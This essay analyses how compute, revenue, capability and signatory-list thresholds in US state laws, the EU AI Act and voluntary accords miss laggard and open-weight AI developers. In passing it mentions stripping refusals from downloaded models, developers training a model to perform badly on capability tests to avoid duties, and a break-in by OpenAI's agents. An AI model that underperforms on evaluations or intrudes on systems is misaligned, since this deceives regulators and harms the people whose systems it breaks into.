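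Any fixed compute threshold can miss developers that match a leader's model later, because reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer seven months behind the leader needs 3.8 times less compute to match its model, and one two years behind needs a hundredth as much. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations then covers the developer seven months behind only if the leader's model took at least 3.8 × 10²⁶.

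However, laggards also use more compute each year. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown fivefold a year since January 2025, its best model would now take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, far above the EU's threshold and just below California's. A fixed threshold therefore covers more of the laggards' new flagships over time, though it still misses models that reproduce older capabilities with little compute.

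California may change its threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that they apply to developers "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the legislature raises the threshold as the frontier moves, laggards will again fall outside the law just as they reach the capabilities that worried legislators. The legislature states in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then need further legislation.

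### Modified models and borrowed data

Removing the refusals from a downloaded powerful model takes hardly any compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total compute, but a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. A small firm that modifies someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside SB 53.

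Distillation is harder to deal with. The EU AI Act counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data, while SB 53 doesn't mention it. But counting it would change little. For each token it generates, a model needs roughly two FLOP per active parameter (a parameter used for that token). If Claude had 100 billion active parameters, an invented figure, generating the 1.5 trillion tokens that Alibaba may have collected would have taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the EU's threshold and 0.3% of California's.

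Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, saves far more compute than it takes to generate those answers. If it cuts the compute needed for a capability fivefold, a laggard can use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁶. Distillation can therefore put a developer below the compute threshold without making its model less capable.

New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version dropped that provision, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The provision would have been difficult to enforce, because the state would have had to prove the distillation. It also applied to smaller models with abilities similar to the original's, so it might not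 have covered Moonshot's Kimi K3, which may be larger than the Claude models that Moonshot is accused of copying.

### Revenue

California, New York and Illinois use revenue to decide how much a developer above the compute threshold has to do. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, a large developer has to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A smaller one only has to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits.

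A revenue threshold protects start-ups from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's models are. A developer that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing from them. Amazon and Alibaba qualify as large developers once one of their models crosses the compute threshold, however far they are behind the leaders.

A revenue test also identifies large developers late. Suppose a start-up begins earning $50 million a month in July 2027. It earns $300 million that year and $600 million the next, so it first counts as large in January 2029, a year and a half after the revenue began. In Illinois, a newly large developer has another 90 days before the audit requirement starts, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most published estimates of the lag between leading and laggard developers are much shorter than this delay.

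An earlier version of California's law covered smaller developers. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, lists the concessions the bill's supporters made to reduce opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped audits that would have started in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a developer.

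### Measured capability

In August 2026, the White House told leading AI companies about a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the programme covers only closed American models whose benchmark scores show "state-of-the-art" cyber capability. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it exempts Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones. People familiar with the programme told the Wall Street Journal that it would probably cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*).

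"State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so it rises whenever a leader improves. Claude Mythos Preview would surely have met it in April. By August, GLM-5.3 completed about as many full exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, but Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead, so GLM-5.3 might not have counted as state-of-the-art even if it had been a closed American model. A rule that uses this standard can miss a laggard's model, however dangerous it is, as long as another developer is further ahead.

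The exemption for open weights widens the gap. CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models, but it tested GLM-5.2 only after its release. According to Xinhua, exempt models may still face review later if their capabilities advance sharply. A later review could work for a developer's next model, but it comes too late for one that people have already downloaded.

State law covers the release of model weights better. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The EU AI Act exempts open models from some requirements, unless they pose systemic risk.

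### Lists of names

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is only morally binding, and only on the companies whose executives signed it. Its four layers of control are checks on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that examines those checks, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text sets no penalties or timeline.

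Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul or later | Published a framework by December 2025 | Signed the Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
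| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, SpaceXAI, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No |

Some laggards are willing to make commitments. Naver, Cohere and the start-up Magic have all published frameworks, although none of them is near the frontier. But The Next Web reports that Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and published no framework for GLM-5.2. Moonshot, which had the open-weight model closest to the frontier in December, is on neither the list of signatories nor the list of developers with published frameworks.

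A list also goes out of date. SpaceXAI has fallen behind since it signed in Seoul, and Moonshot has overtaken several of the other signatories. Negotiators would have to keep inviting new members, and the ones they most need may have the least reason to accept.

### Few members or many

An agreement among three developers is easier to reach and check than one among thirteen. Three developers form 3 pairs that might distrust each other, compared with 78 for thirteen. If each member independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, all three do so 73% of the time, but all thirteen only 25% of the time. The number of members matters most for promises that lapse when any competitor is careless, as some of Anthropic's do.

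New rules also burden small firms more than large firms. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of the trade group CCIA, said in December that inconsistent state rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses. The stated reason for SB 53's high thresholds is similar, to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. No one benefits when a start-up has to write a long safety framework for a harmless model.

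The case for covering more developers is that laggards are only a short time behind the leaders and some releases can't be undone. A legislature that waits until a laggard is obviously dangerous has only a few months to act. At the same discussion, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a proposal for a three-year ban on states making their own rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Three years is nine times as long as the lag of a developer four months behind.

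Covering more developers would be easier to defend if the duties were lighter for those that can still correct their mistakes. If a laggard keeps its weights private, a law could exempt it until its model turns out to be dangerous. The law could still require tests before any developer publishes weights.

A law can cover foreign laggards more easily than it can make them comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any developer above the thresholds whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. But a Chinese laboratory with no American office can probably ignore a fine. The fines are also small relative to developers' earnings. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million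 when it amended its law. Even the smallest developer that counts as large earns $500 million a year.

### Duties that begin at a stated capability

A law could name a dangerous capability and impose duties on every developer that reaches it, whether or not it is a leader. For example, the law could require strong safeguards from any developer whose model scores at least 50% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws in Chrome. The threshold wouldn't rise as the leading models improved, so laggards would come under the law as they caught up. Regulators could remove the duty once defences made the capability harmless.

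The timing works only if regulators write the rule early. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If developers got 90 days to comply, as with Illinois's audits, regulators would have had 53 days to notice the new danger, choose a test and pass the rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, so the 90-day compliance period alone would have been too long.

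Regulators therefore have to name the capability before anyone has it, and require developers to comply before release. This is feasible for some dangers. METR notes that nine of the twelve published frameworks already state capability thresholds, and that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached.

Capability is harder to check than compute, though. A developer can't be sure of a model's score before training it. It might also try to escape the duties by testing half-heartedly or training the model to do badly on the test. Only seven of the twelve frameworks promise evaluations designed to bring out everything a model can do. Outside testers would help but would need access before release.

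A law could combine the two measures by requiring developers above a low compute threshold to test their models, then imposing further duties based on the results. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have included DeepSeek-R1. The tests needn't cost a small firm much. At AISI's estimate of $46 per attempt, ten attempts by GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network would cost $460, although the firm would also have to pay people to run them and interpret the results.

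Open-weight models need a lower threshold because other people can keep training them. Further training by Z.ai raised the ExploitBench score from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 54% for GLM-5.3. With a single threshold of 50%, Z.ai could have published GLM-5.2 without any special duties, and another skilled developer could then have trained it past the threshold. A margin large enough to prevent this would put the open-weight threshold at about 22%, which GLM-5.2 would have crossed. The lower threshold might have delayed or stopped the release of GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used a month later to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.
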